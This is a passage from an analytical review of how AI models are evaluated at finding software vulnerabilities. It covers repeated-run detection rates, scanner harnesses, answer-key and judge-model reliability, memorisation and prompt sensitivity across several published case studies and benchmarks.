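Opus 4.6 went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw to finding it every time, without being told which function to read. This is probably the best evidence in these case reports that the protocol can determine whether a model finds a multi-step flaw. However, it comes from only three runs, by a company with a product to sell. Vidoc Security also does not report how many other findings the agents returned from the remaining pieces, which a user would have to read too. GPT-5.4's three misses are harder to explain, since it did well on the OpenBSD function in Semgrep's test. Its answer in that test never mentioned the wraparound, so stricter grading of the three misses may account for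 some of the difference.

In May 2026, Isaac David and Arthur Gervais of University College London ran a more formal test, reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, with read-only tools, three attempts per flaw and up to 20 turns. The worker prompt was written for systems code and listed kinds of error to look for. A second model call checked each finding, and the researchers then judged by hand whether it matched the flaw that the public patch fixed.

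GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and Kimi K2 in none. A model labeled Claude Opus 4.7 in the paper found it once. Its listed identifier, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so the result is not evidence about Opus 4.7. None of the three models found the OpenBSD flaw in any attempt.

In Fort's test, Kimi K2 flagged the flawed FreeBSD function in every run and earned an A− on OpenBSD. When given the whole FreeBSD file instead, it repeatedly proposed problems close to the real one.

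David and Gervais report that the models usually failed by committing early to a plausible alternative. In the 4,461-line OpenBSD file, the models reported problems with urgent pointers, data reassembly and malformed option lengths. The flawed routine takes up only 179 of those lines. Across the six flaws, the three models made 54 attempts and submitted 53 candidates, six of which matched the target. In one other case, GPT-5.5 was working on one listed flaw and found another in the same file. The checking step did not solve the problem, because it accepted many of the other candidates.

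The protocol made it more likely that a worker would report a suspicious line instead of the real flaw, because each worker stopped after submitting one finding. In Vidoc Security's set-up, a suspicious line in one piece of code could not prevent a flaw in another from being reported. David and Gervais couldn't measure false alarms because their test had no clean files, which they recommend adding. They also argue that anyone who reports a success should report the attempts, candidates and cost behind it.

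### Scanning a directory and a kernel

*System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanning harness that Fort built in response to the complaint about isolated code. It sends every file through three stages. First, a model writes a security briefing on the file. A second call then looks for flaws, using that briefing and some worked examples. The third stage is several rounds of review meant to discard false findings. The reviewing model can search the repository for text but cannot run code or choose where to go next.

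He ran each of six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times on the version before the fix and three times on the version after it. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the old version and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the new one. The second figure counts only reports of this flaw, not other false alarms in the file.

Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test on the isolated function, which allows a rough comparison. In that test, GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B together flagged the flawed function in nine of nine runs and the patched one in four of nine. With the scanner, they flagged the flawed code in six of nine runs and the patched code in one of nine. Detections and false alarms both fell by three, so the gap between flawed and patched code stayed at five runs out of nine. The prompt experiments showed a similar pattern. Keeping the same gap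 is still a good result, because the scanner had the harder task of searching 1,653 lines instead of one function.

Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the review stage. He ranked them by confidence, examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Fort says all his model calls, including the tests and a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost under $100.

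He argues that pointing the scanner at any directory containing the flawed FreeBSD file would give the same result, since it treats each file separately. The scanner would detect the flaw just as well, but a person would have to pick it out from a list that also included findings from every other file.

*System Over Model, Tested* reports an independent rerun by clearbluejar, who used the same scanner with two open-weight models that fit on a home graphics card. The scan covered the directory that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Both models had found the flaw when they scanned its file alone, but they missed it in the first run on the directory.

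Gemma 4 31B described a length check that does not exist and concluded that the copy was safe. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw, but its three review rounds returned uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the harness dropped the finding.

In later repeats of the stage that had failed, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. The first run was unlucky, and anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that the models weren't good enough. The repeats don't give a detection rate for the full harness because they cover only the failed stage.

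False alarms persisted across repeated runs. clearbluejar checked all 30 findings from Gemma's first run against the source code and found one real defect, a deadlock unrelated to the known flaw. An added stage required the same model to trace each finding back to a place where outside input enters. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, it passed this stage in all five tries. The remaining findings still need checking by hand, and the post does not say whether they include the deadlock. The post's writer sells a course on building such systems.

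### Heelan's hundred runs

An older experiment has the most repeated runs on one flaw. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had found himself in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-37778, as neither trivial nor "insanely complicated". While handling a login, the code frees a user's record on the assumption that it will be replaced or never used again. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to work out when the code frees the record, notice that some paths do not replace it, and realise that other code can still use it.

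Heelan gave o3 the login handler, the functions it calls up to three calls deep, and the code that sets up and closes connections, about 3,300 lines in total. He chose the code by a rule that an automated tool could follow, so that the test would resemble a real system, but he set the depth to include all the code needed to find the flaw. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for, explained what ksmbd does, and asked the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether the prompt's wording helped.

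In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for every command, about 12,000 lines, and it found the flaw once in 100 runs. A drop from 8 to 1 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the true rates are uncertain. The 95% intervals are about 4% to 15% for the smaller input and 0.2% to 5% for the larger.

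For the first test, he reports 8 detections, 66 runs that found no bug and 28 false positives, which makes 102 outcomes from 100 runs. He calls the false positives "reports", so perhaps a run or two produced more than one. The discrepancy hardly affects the detection rate, which would be 7.8% instead of 8% if there had been 102 runs.

One run in the larger test missed the known flaw and was scored as a failure, but its report described a similar flaw in the code for logging off that nobody had reported before. This second flaw depends on two connections sharing a session at the same time.

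All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but they still illustrate how much a detection rate depends on the number of runs. If a reviewer finds a flaw with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Detection rate per run | At least one detection in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
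|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57% | 28 |
| 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 10% | 230 |

Someone who ran o3 once on the smaller input would most likely have reported that it can't find the flaw, but after ten runs would more likely than not have reported that it can. Both reports would accurately describe the same model on the same code.

Repeating the review also produces more false reports. At Heelan's rate of 28 false reports per hundred runs, the 28 runs needed for a 90% chance of finding the flaw would produce about eight false reports. A reviewer who doesn't already know which report is right would have to check them all.

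The formula also applies to only one flaw at a time. If a reviewer always finds half of a project's flaws and never finds the other half, its average detection rate is 50%. From that rate, the formula would predict that ten runs are nearly certain to find any given flaw, but they would find the same half as one run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight misses on the OpenBSD function look more like a flaw it doesn't find than like bad luck, while Gemma's single miss on the FreeBSD flaw was almost certainly bad luck. One run of each model would not have been enough to distinguish these cases.

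Newer models are more consistent at finding the same flaws from run to run, but still far from perfect. *Antaeus* (2026) compared several harnesses, running each three times with models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On average, a confirmed flaw turned up in at most about 81% of runs when the model reviewed every function in turn, and in under 60% when an agent chose what to read. These averages include only flaws that a harness found at least once, so they are higher than a detection rate for all flaws would be. The agents' lower figure makes sense, since they read only some of the functions and may have read different ones each time.

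### Whether recognising a flaw counts as finding it

Fort and Semgrep disagree about what the tests on isolated functions prove. Semgrep argues that finding a known flaw again means little without knowing how many false positives someone had to review and whether the technique works on other flaws. It compares the tests to vendors' rush to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, after it became public. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion of Fort's results, compares searching a codebase to finding a needle in a haystack, and judging an isolated function to telling a needle from a single straw. The commenter cites the 12 false alarms in 18 runs as a sign that the models were poor even at the second task.

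Fort replies that a well-designed harness narrows the search before the reviewer reads anything, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. If cheap models can recognise a flaw once they are looking at it, a company can have them read all the code instead of hoping that one expensive model looks in the right place. He does not claim that the small models can search a code base unaided, and he says his results do not test that.

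Semgrep overstates how much help Fort gave the models. It says AISLE told them how each vulnerability works, but by Fort's account the FreeBSD prompt explained where the length came from and the OpenBSD prompt pointed to wraparound. Although these are large hints, the models still had to work out part of each vulnerability themselves.

Still, the objection is strong, because Fort already knew the function was flawed when he chose it. A harness searching for unknown flaws also has to send the reviewer thousands of sound functions. In a kernel of 35,000 files, a reviewer that never missed a flaw and raised a false alarm on only 1% of sound files would still raise about 350 false alarms. This is why the result on the patched function matters more to the argument than the eight detections, and why Fort himself now stresses the need for a review stage.

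Semgrep recommends using fixed rules to pick out code worth examining and a language model to examine it, which is close to what it sells. It cites the better results on single functions as support. But Semgrep, too, picked those functions because it knew where the flaws were. The test shows how much a perfect filter would help, but doesn't show that Semgrep's rules would have selected either function.

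The companies in this debate have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Anthropic, which sells the model, credits the model. AISLE and Vidoc Security, which sell systems built around models, both conclude that the system matters most. Their interest is a reason to trust their tables more than their headlines, but not to dismiss their measurements, which they published in some detail.

Epoch AI, a research group with no such product, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The group thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at picking out the findings that matter. It also warns that companies began spending far more on such searches when the model appeared, including up to $100 million in credits from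 Anthropic, so the surge in reported flaws could partly reflect the extra spending.

That fits the FreeBSD flaw well. Small models recognised it when given the function, often found it when given the file, and reported it among many false alarms when given a directory. The OpenBSD flaw fits less well, because most models failed to explain it even when given the right function. When models had to find the right function in the file, only Vidoc Security's runs of Opus 4.6 fully identified the flaw. Fort reported bug candidates from his scan of the OpenBSD kernel but did not say that the scanner had found this flaw, and he may have scanned a version that already contained the fix.

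## How the answer key and the grader change the detection rate

Of Semgrep's 40 answers about the OpenBSD function, either four or 32 counted as successes, depending on the pass mark. A detection rate can change even if the model, the code and the answers stay the same, because it also depends on the answer key and on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer matches the key.

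### Where answer keys come from

Most public test sets take their labels from fix commits. This takes little effort and yields thousands of samples, but many of the labels are wrong. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three popular collections. Only 47 in Devign, 39 in BigVul and 65 in DiverseVul contained a flaw. Often, a mislabelled function had changed only because the fix to another function required it, for instance when the fix added a buffer-size parameter that every caller had to supply. On these 300 functions, a reviewer that was always right would have a recall of only about 50%.

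Expert confirmation removes many of these errors but takes a lot of time. The two security researchers who did the checking spent more than 150 hours on it. They initially agreed on 82% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 82%, with about 50% expected by chance, gives a chance-corrected score of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Careful reading can't settle every disagreement. If a missing check could go in a function or in its caller, for example, someone has to decide which one contains the flaw. Risse and colleagues chose the called function.

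A test that runs the code and triggers the flaw is the strongest evidence that the flaw exists, but no number of failed attempts proves that code is sound. An answer key that requires working demonstrations, like Georgian's, therefore leaves out real flaws that are hard to trigger. I expect it to miss multi-step flaws most often, since a demonstration has to meet every condition at once. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crash also doesn't show that the reviewer explained the flaw correctly.

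### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Of 81 papers on machine learning for flaw detection published at leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% defined the task as deciding whether a single function has a flaw. Risse and colleagues doubt that this can be decided. Their sample contained 151 functions with real flaws, and they could not establish any of those flaws from the function alone.

In one example, a function divides by num_splits, a number supplied by its caller. The program crashes if the number is zero, but every caller might check for that first, so the function's code alone doesn't show whether the crash can happen. Depending on the collection, the missing fact was the behaviour of another function in 43% to 52% of cases and the value of an argument in 40% to 47%. The rest depended on type declarations, global definitions or the system on which the program runs.

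*ChainVul* put the share of flaws that depend on outside code at 59.7%. The difference is probably due to how the two studies defined dependence. Sun and colleagues looked for the statements that explain a known flaw, while Risse and colleagues asked whether a reader could be sure that the flaw was real, which also requires knowing what callers can pass in. Without that knowledge, a reader can't be certain that even a copy without a length check is a flaw.

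A "secure" label can also depend on code outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the researchers could invent a reasonable surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable.

In the experiments that showed reviewers one function at a time, a reviewer that flagged a patched function may have misread the code, or it may have assumed a careless caller that the project doesn't have. Fort's models made this kind of assumption when they reported that the length in the patched FreeBSD function could be negative. When the code is consistent with either a careful or a careless caller, a prompt can change the verdict by changing which one the reviewer assumes. This may partly explain why recall and false alarms rose and fell together in those experiments. PrimeVul's stricter rules reduce wrong labels, but they don't supply the missing callers. Tests on single functions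 can still compare two prompts fairly, but their scores are poor estimates of how a reviewer would do with a whole project.

Systems can still score well on such collections without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published system had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best system. A general chat model not trained on the collection has less opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

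### Right verdict, wrong reason

If the grader checks only the verdict, a reviewer that blames the wrong line of a flawed function scores the same as one that finds the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads out of bounds when it copies text with strncpy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the function vulnerable but blamed a call to sprintf and described the use of strncpy as good practice. A developer who followed this report would probably change the sprintf call and leave the flaw in place.

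Lu and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct verdict but give the wrong cause. They gave ten models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 114 known flaws and their patched versions, along with surrounding code such as callers and type definitions. Each model judged every version twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw, for a total of 4,560 answers. GPT-5 then compared the cause given in each answer with a reference that experts had verified. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong cause.

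Some of the 2,394 correct verdicts must be about patched functions, because only 2,280 of the answers concerned flawed code, so these verdicts alone don't show what share of detected flaws the models explained wrongly. The recall figures are more informative about this. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the flawed functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its detections had the wrong cause. The strongest models had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for verdicts alone, and about 29% to 50% when the cause also had to be right.

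In October 2026, Hu and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. They showed four models 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a version with a use-after-free flaw and a fixed version. Two security experts read the models' explanations. The first column below is calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate.

| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Right type of flaw named | Patched functions flagged |
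|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 16% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 13% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66% | 3% | 74% |

Requiring the exact type of flaw is harsh, because a use after free often results from another mistake. Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974 for a function in the Linux kernel. The CVE entry describes a reference-counting error in that function that leads to a use after free, but Hu and colleagues objected that the CVE is a reference-counting defect and not a use after free. The model may have recalled a different flaw in the right function.

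Hu and colleagues also report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their table supports a figure that high only for Sonnet 5. That model cited outside knowledge, such as CVE numbers, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. It also made claims that the code shown could not confirm in 34% of its answers, possibly including some of the same ones. The two problems therefore affect at most about 61% of its answers, compared with at most 28% for any of the other three models.

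Many of the unverifiable claims were about functions the model could not see, and a reviewer given only a slice of the code can hardly avoid making assumptions about the rest. Lu and colleagues, who supplied more of the surrounding code, found that models invented variables or calls less often than they misread code or reasoned badly. Models often ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as an existing check. Errors also tended to occur together. For instance, a model might misread a branch and then base its next step on that mistake. Compounding errors like this would matter most for multi-step flaws, where each conclusion depends on earlier ones.

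### What counts as finding the flaw

A grader can accept any correct verdict, require the right function, require the right cause, or require that acting on the finding would remove the flaw. The next table applies these rules to Sonnet 4.5's warning about sprintf and to the typical answer in Semgrep's test, which named two missing checks in the OpenBSD function but not the wraparound that connects them.

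| Rule | Blames sprintf instead of strncpy | Names both missing checks but no wraparound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Found | Found |
| Right function | Found | Found |
| Right cause | Missed | Missed |
| Would have led to the fix | Missed | Probably found |

Grading by the fix, as Airbnb did, comes closest to measuring what a development team needs to know. Requiring the right cause is better for studying whether a model can reason through a multi-step flaw, because a reviewer can recommend a useful check without understanding why the code needs it.

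Graders also have to decide how to score an answer that gives the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues count it as a miss, but they don't count a flag on patched code as a false alarm if the explanation recognises the fix or raises a different concern, so their reasoning-based precision is not comparable with that of studies that count every flag on patched code as a false alarm. The difference is probably small, since only 14 of the 400 answers that experts examined qualified for this exception.

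### How well judge models agree with experts

Few research teams can read thousands of explanations, so many use a language model to grade them. Lu and colleagues tested their grader, GPT-5, on 200 answers it had marked as matching the reference cause and 200 it had marked as not matching. Two experts coded the answers independently, with a kappa of 0.85, and then resolved their disagreements. Judged against their consensus, 1.5% of GPT-5's matches and 9% of its mismatches were wrong, so it was too strict more often than too lenient. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share with a wrong cause falls only from 30.3% to about 28.6%.

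GPT-5 had a relatively easy task because it compared two short statements of a cause. Judges do worse when they have no reference and must check the reasoning against the code. Hu and colleagues inserted known errors into structured explanations, for instance by reversing the order in which a program allocates and frees memory. In explanations of use-after-free flaws, GPT-4.1 caught none of these reversals and DeepSeek-V3 caught 62%, while Mistral Large and a rule-based check caught all of them. When the three models listed the errors they found in the same 3,000 unaltered explanations, one reported about 20,900 and the others about 10,100 and 10,300.

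*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), which covers code review in general, reports a judge validated at a kappa of 0.75. If both outcomes are equally common, that means agreement on about 88% of cases. Given only the changed lines, eight models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. A judge that errs in one case in eight could easily hide a difference of a few points between two prompts, or create one if it is biased toward a certain style of answer.

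Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not validate their judge against human labels at scale, and its "unknown" verdicts could explain most of the gap between two of the models. On Airbnb's 40 pull requests, GPT-5.5 had 21 detections and Sonnet 4.6 had 13. The judge returned "unknown" for one of GPT-5.5's reviews and seven of Sonnet's, and these did not count as detections. If all eight had found the flaw, the scores would have been 22 and 20. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri acknowledge that the judge, which was also GPT-5.5, may favour its own findings. They also want to test whether it penalises reviewers that describe a real flaw as poor code quality, as Sonnet sometimes did.

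### True findings that are not in the key

An answer key built from known flaws is almost always incomplete. Liu and Gao note that even in a PrimeVul pair, the vulnerable version may contain problems beyond the one the patch fixed. The grader must then decide how to treat a finding that matches nothing in the key.

Suppose a project has 20 real flaws and the answer key lists eight. A reviewer reports ten findings, of which five are in the key, three are real but unlisted, and two are false. The reviewer's true recall is 8/20 = 40% and true precision is 8/10 = 80%. A grader who ignores unlisted findings, as Airbnb's did, gets a recall of 5/8 = 63% and cannot calculate precision. A grader who counts unlisted findings as false alarms gets a precision of 5/10 = 50%.

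Checking this reviewer's unlisted findings and adding the real ones to the key raises its recall to 8/11, or 73%. It also biases the key against reviewers whose unlisted findings are not added. Suppose a second reviewer also finds five of the originally listed flaws, plus three unlisted ones that the first reviewer missed. If nobody adds those three, its recall against the new key is 5/11, or 45%, even though it found as many real flaws as the first.

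The same risk applies to any vendor that builds a benchmark and also sells a reviewer. GitHub, which sells Copilot code review, published an open benchmark for code review in October 2026. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as using representative pull requests, "multi-source ground truth" and calibrated evaluation. Combining sources should make the answer key more complete, but it also favours any tool that supplies entries and is then scored against them, unless competitors' extra findings get the same check. To interpret a vendor's score on its own benchmark, a reader needs to know how many entries came from the vendor's tool.

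Another benchmark, also called ReviewBench, avoids that problem by starting from people's comments. Hollon (2026) explains in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* that LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, turned comments from trusted reviewers into a list of concrete issues. Such an answer key leaves out any issues the human reviewers missed.

Vendors' results on ordinary bugs show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, the vendor Greptile reported a recall of 82% on 50 bugs, but scored 45% when its competitor Augment Code tested it on the same five repositories. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95% interval around 41 detections out of 50 is about 69% to 90%. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* notes that Augment had added issues to the original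 key. Those additions would explain the whole drop only if they expanded the key from 50 issues to about 91 and Greptile missed every new one, so the settings or the grading may have changed too. DeepSource and Qodo are also vendors.

Martian's online benchmark of code reviewers covers nearly 300,000 pull requests. Martian counts how many of a reviewer's comments developers act on. Qodo notes that Martian calls this count a proxy for recall, because true recall requires knowing the total number of bugs.

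### Flaws that a model may have seen in training

In Hu and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5 cited CVE numbers, which suggests that it had memorized some public flaws from its training data. This helped it little, since most of its claims from outside knowledge were wrong and its accuracy was 59%, the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never cited outside knowledge. Gemma never did either, and GPT-5.5 did so in only 2% of its answers. These models may still have seen the flaws in training, because a model can use memorized information without mentioning it.

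To check for memorization, Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public set of short test programs, without changing what the programs do. Across the ten models, the average F1 for answers with the right cause fell from 53% to 27% with the basic prompt, and from 62% to 48% when the prompt named the type of flaw. Memorization of the originals would produce such a drop, but so would rewritten code that is harder to analyze.

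Liu and Gao could not rule out that their models had already seen PrimeVul's functions. Exposure would not by itself make the results differ between their sets of notes, but it could make an existing difference larger or smaller. A model that has memorized a flaw can more easily reject a false assurance about it, so false assurances might do more harm on unfamiliar code.

Testing on unpublished flaws, as Airbnb and Georgian did, avoids the problem more directly, but outsiders can't inspect the code or regrade the answers while the flaws remain secret. Flaws disclosed after a model's training ended are a compromise. Anyone can check them, but researchers need a new set for each generation of models.

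## How sensitivity to the protocol is measured and reported

Language models choose their words partly at random, and agents also vary in which files they open. Two reviews with the same protocol can therefore give different results, so a change of prompt matters only if it changes the score by more than the score varies between repeated runs of the same protocol.

### Variation when nothing changes

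Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports an early public measurement. The company had two coding agents search 11 open-source Python web applications, about 800,000 lines in total, for six types of flaw. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, both long out of date. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 of the agents' combined findings by hand.

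Claude Code was right in 46 of 330 findings (14%) and Codex in 21 of 115 (18%). Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates and the remainders false positive rates, but in the usual terms they are precision and one minus precision. The trial could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained.

For three of the applications, Semgrep ran the same prompt three times to look for one type of flaw, insecure direct object references. A program with this flaw shows a record to anyone who supplies its number, without checking that the person may see it. In one application, successive runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, and the three lists only partly overlapped. Semgrep doesn't report how many were real, but some probably were, since all ten of Claude Code's findings of this type in that application were correct in the main trial.

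Those ten findings also affect one of the trial's main conclusions. Semgrep reports that Claude Code did best on this type of flaw, with a precision of 22% (13 correct findings out of 59). Outside that one application, only 3 of 49 findings (6%) were correct. The result comes from a single run and depends mostly on an application where the number of findings varied almost fourfold between runs, so it is weak evidence about which flaws the model found most easily.

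The prompt may have added to the false alarms. Whether or not an application had flaws of the given type, the prompt told the agent that somebody had reported several and asked it to find them all. In Yang's proofreading experiment, overstating the number of errors led models to report errors that did not exist. Semgrep did not test a neutral prompt.

Semgrep suspects that the agents' findings vary because the agents lose details when they compress a large code base to fit their context window. That is plausible, but random word choice would also cause some variation, and the trial did not separate the two causes. The variation causes trouble for companies whose tracking systems mark a flaw as fixed when the finding disappears.

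In *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection*, an article sponsored by Semgrep, DeLancey (2025) concludes that a single benchmark run is anecdotal and that people should test repeatedly on real code. The advice is sound, but Semgrep's own main results come from one run of each agent.

### Three models and one shared issue

Echo, another company that sells security products, compared different models in November 2026. IT Business Net carried its announcement on 18 November as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). The announcement led with the finding that three models had agreed on only one of 121 potential issues.

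In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same harness and the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no input could reach, which left 121. Of these, 100 were each reported by a single model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

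The counts don't establish Echo's interpretation that the choice of model determines which flaws a team sees, because low recall and chance would produce almost the same counts. Suppose a project had 287 issues and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each one. On average, about 100 issues would be found by exactly one model, 20 by exactly two and 1.3 by all three. Three runs of a single model with the same low recall could give the same pattern.

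Comparing two runs of one model would settle whether Echo's models really find different flaws, but Mitchell's account does not include such a comparison. As a rough guide, two runs of the same configuration in Georgian's trial shared between 35% and 83% of the flaws that either run found. The corresponding figure for Echo's models, pooled over the three pairs, is about 9%. The models therefore probably do differ, but the two trials used different code, harnesses and rules for deciding when two reports describe the same issue.

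Some of the disagreement was over whether a behaviour was a flaw and how severe it was. Mitchell reports that, in one JavaScript package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not count it as a flaw because the documentation described the behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low. GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently detected the behaviour, so counting only reported flaws can understate how often models detect the same things. Across all 121 issues, the models rated 45% high or critical, and 26% kept such a rating after validation.

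### Counting changed verdicts

Researchers can compare two prompts more precisely if they test both on the same functions. Most verdicts will usually be the same under both prompts, and McNemar's exact test uses only those that change, because only they affect which prompt flags more. If the prompts were equally likely to produce a flag, each changed verdict would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

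Shahriar and colleagues applied this test to all their recall gaps and published some of the underlying counts. The next table shows three of these gaps for the author texts, all for the vulnerable C and C++ functions, with p-values calculated from the counts.

| Model and text | Flagged only with the prestigious author | Flagged only with the less prestigious author | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, security background | 15 | 12 | 0.70 |
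| GPT 5.2, security background | 23 | 5 | 0.001 |
| GPT 5.2, performance record | 11 | 15 | 0.56 |

Claude's recall differed by less than one point between the two author names, but switching the name changed its verdict on 27 individual flaws. GPT 5.2's verdict changed on 28 flaws, 23 of them in the same direction, a split that would rarely arise by chance.

Shahriar and colleagues interpret Claude's 27 changed verdicts as two opposite effects of the author text that cancel out. But the text may have had no effect, and the verdicts may have changed only because Claude's answers vary randomly from one run to the next. Random variation would also produce about the same number of changes in each direction.

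Their repeated runs help to judge how likely this is. They drew 180 vulnerable and 180 patched functions from the C and C++ data and ran every condition three times on seven of the models, leaving out Gemini because it was slow. The standard deviation between runs averaged 3.33 percentage points, presumably for the recall gap, since that is what they calculated intervals for. That is 6 of 180 functions. If m verdicts change at random, the number changing in one direction minus the number changing in the other has a standard deviation of √m, so a standard deviation of 6 corresponds to about 36 random changes, or 20% of the functions. Claude changed 27 of 435 verdicts, about 6%, so noise could explain all of its changes unless Claude is much steadier than the average model in the study.

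### Intervals from repeated runs

A confidence interval can describe two different uncertainties. Airbnb's trial ran each set-up once, and its intervals show how much a detection rate might change with a different sample of flaws. Shahriar and colleagues calculated intervals from their three runs, which show how much a recall gap changes when the same models review the same functions again. Those intervals don't show whether other functions would give the same gap.

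The researchers tested 42 gaps in this way, and 37 had an interval that excluded zero. The five exceptions were all for GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One was the effect of the author's security background on GPT 5.2, which had a p-value of about 0.001 on the full set. But its interval on the subset included zero, and its direction reversed when the researchers reran the subset with the randomness setting at zero.

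The effect may still be real. With three runs and a standard deviation of 3.33 points, a 95% interval extends about 8 points either way (4.30 × 3.33 / √3 = 8.3), which is too wide to detect a gap of 4 points. GPT 5.2 also flagged significantly more of the flawed Java and Python functions when the prompt named the senior engineer, by 5.4 and 3.4 points. A small effect in the same direction across three languages is better evidence than one low p-value.

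Most of the other effects were far larger than the noise. Setting the randomness to zero reduced the average gap only from 19.7 to 18.5 points, and the direction stayed the same in 40 of 42 cases.

### Many comparisons and many prompts

A test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no effect. Shahriar and colleagues ran 144 such tests, so about seven would have been significant even if no text had affected any model. They found 133, so chance can explain very little of the overall result. Individual results near the threshold are less secure. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.00035. GPT 5.2's 23-to-5 split has a p-value of about 0.0009, so it would not be significant under this correction, though it might be under a less strict one. In Lira and colleagues' much smaller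 study of callers and callees, only three of twelve comparisons remained significant after correction.

Choosing the best of several prompts creates a similar problem. If four prompts were equally good and chance moved each score independently by about five points, the highest score would on average be about five points too high. Testing the chosen prompt on new code removes this bias. When Liu and Gao did this, their reworded notes raised detection by 8 points instead of the original 18.

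Research on language models in general has found that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect performance. Camarato and colleagues cite work by Sclar and others in which changing only the prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76%. Using larger models or training models to follow instructions did not reliably remove this sensitivity.

POSIX, an index by Chatterjee and others, measures how much the probability of a model's answer changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing its intent. Chatterjee and colleagues found that changing the template mattered most for multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing mattered more when the model wrote freely. POSIX can detect instability before a verdict changes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't show whether the new answer is better.

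A single score does not show how much a model's results depend on the prompt. In PromptAudit, DeepSeek-Coder beat Gemma by 0.305 to 0.109 on effective F1 with a direct question, but lost by 0.307 to 0.451 with step-by-step reasoning. Someone who tried only one of these prompts could have wrongly assumed that the same model would win with the other. For this reason, Camarato and colleagues present their results as evidence about particular templates and ask that evaluations explicitly describe sensitivity to the prompt.

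Averaging over prompts can also mislead. Mistral's recall gap for an earlier verdict was −9 points with one wording and +22 with the other. The average of +6 looks like a mild effect in the expected direction, but neither prompt produced one.

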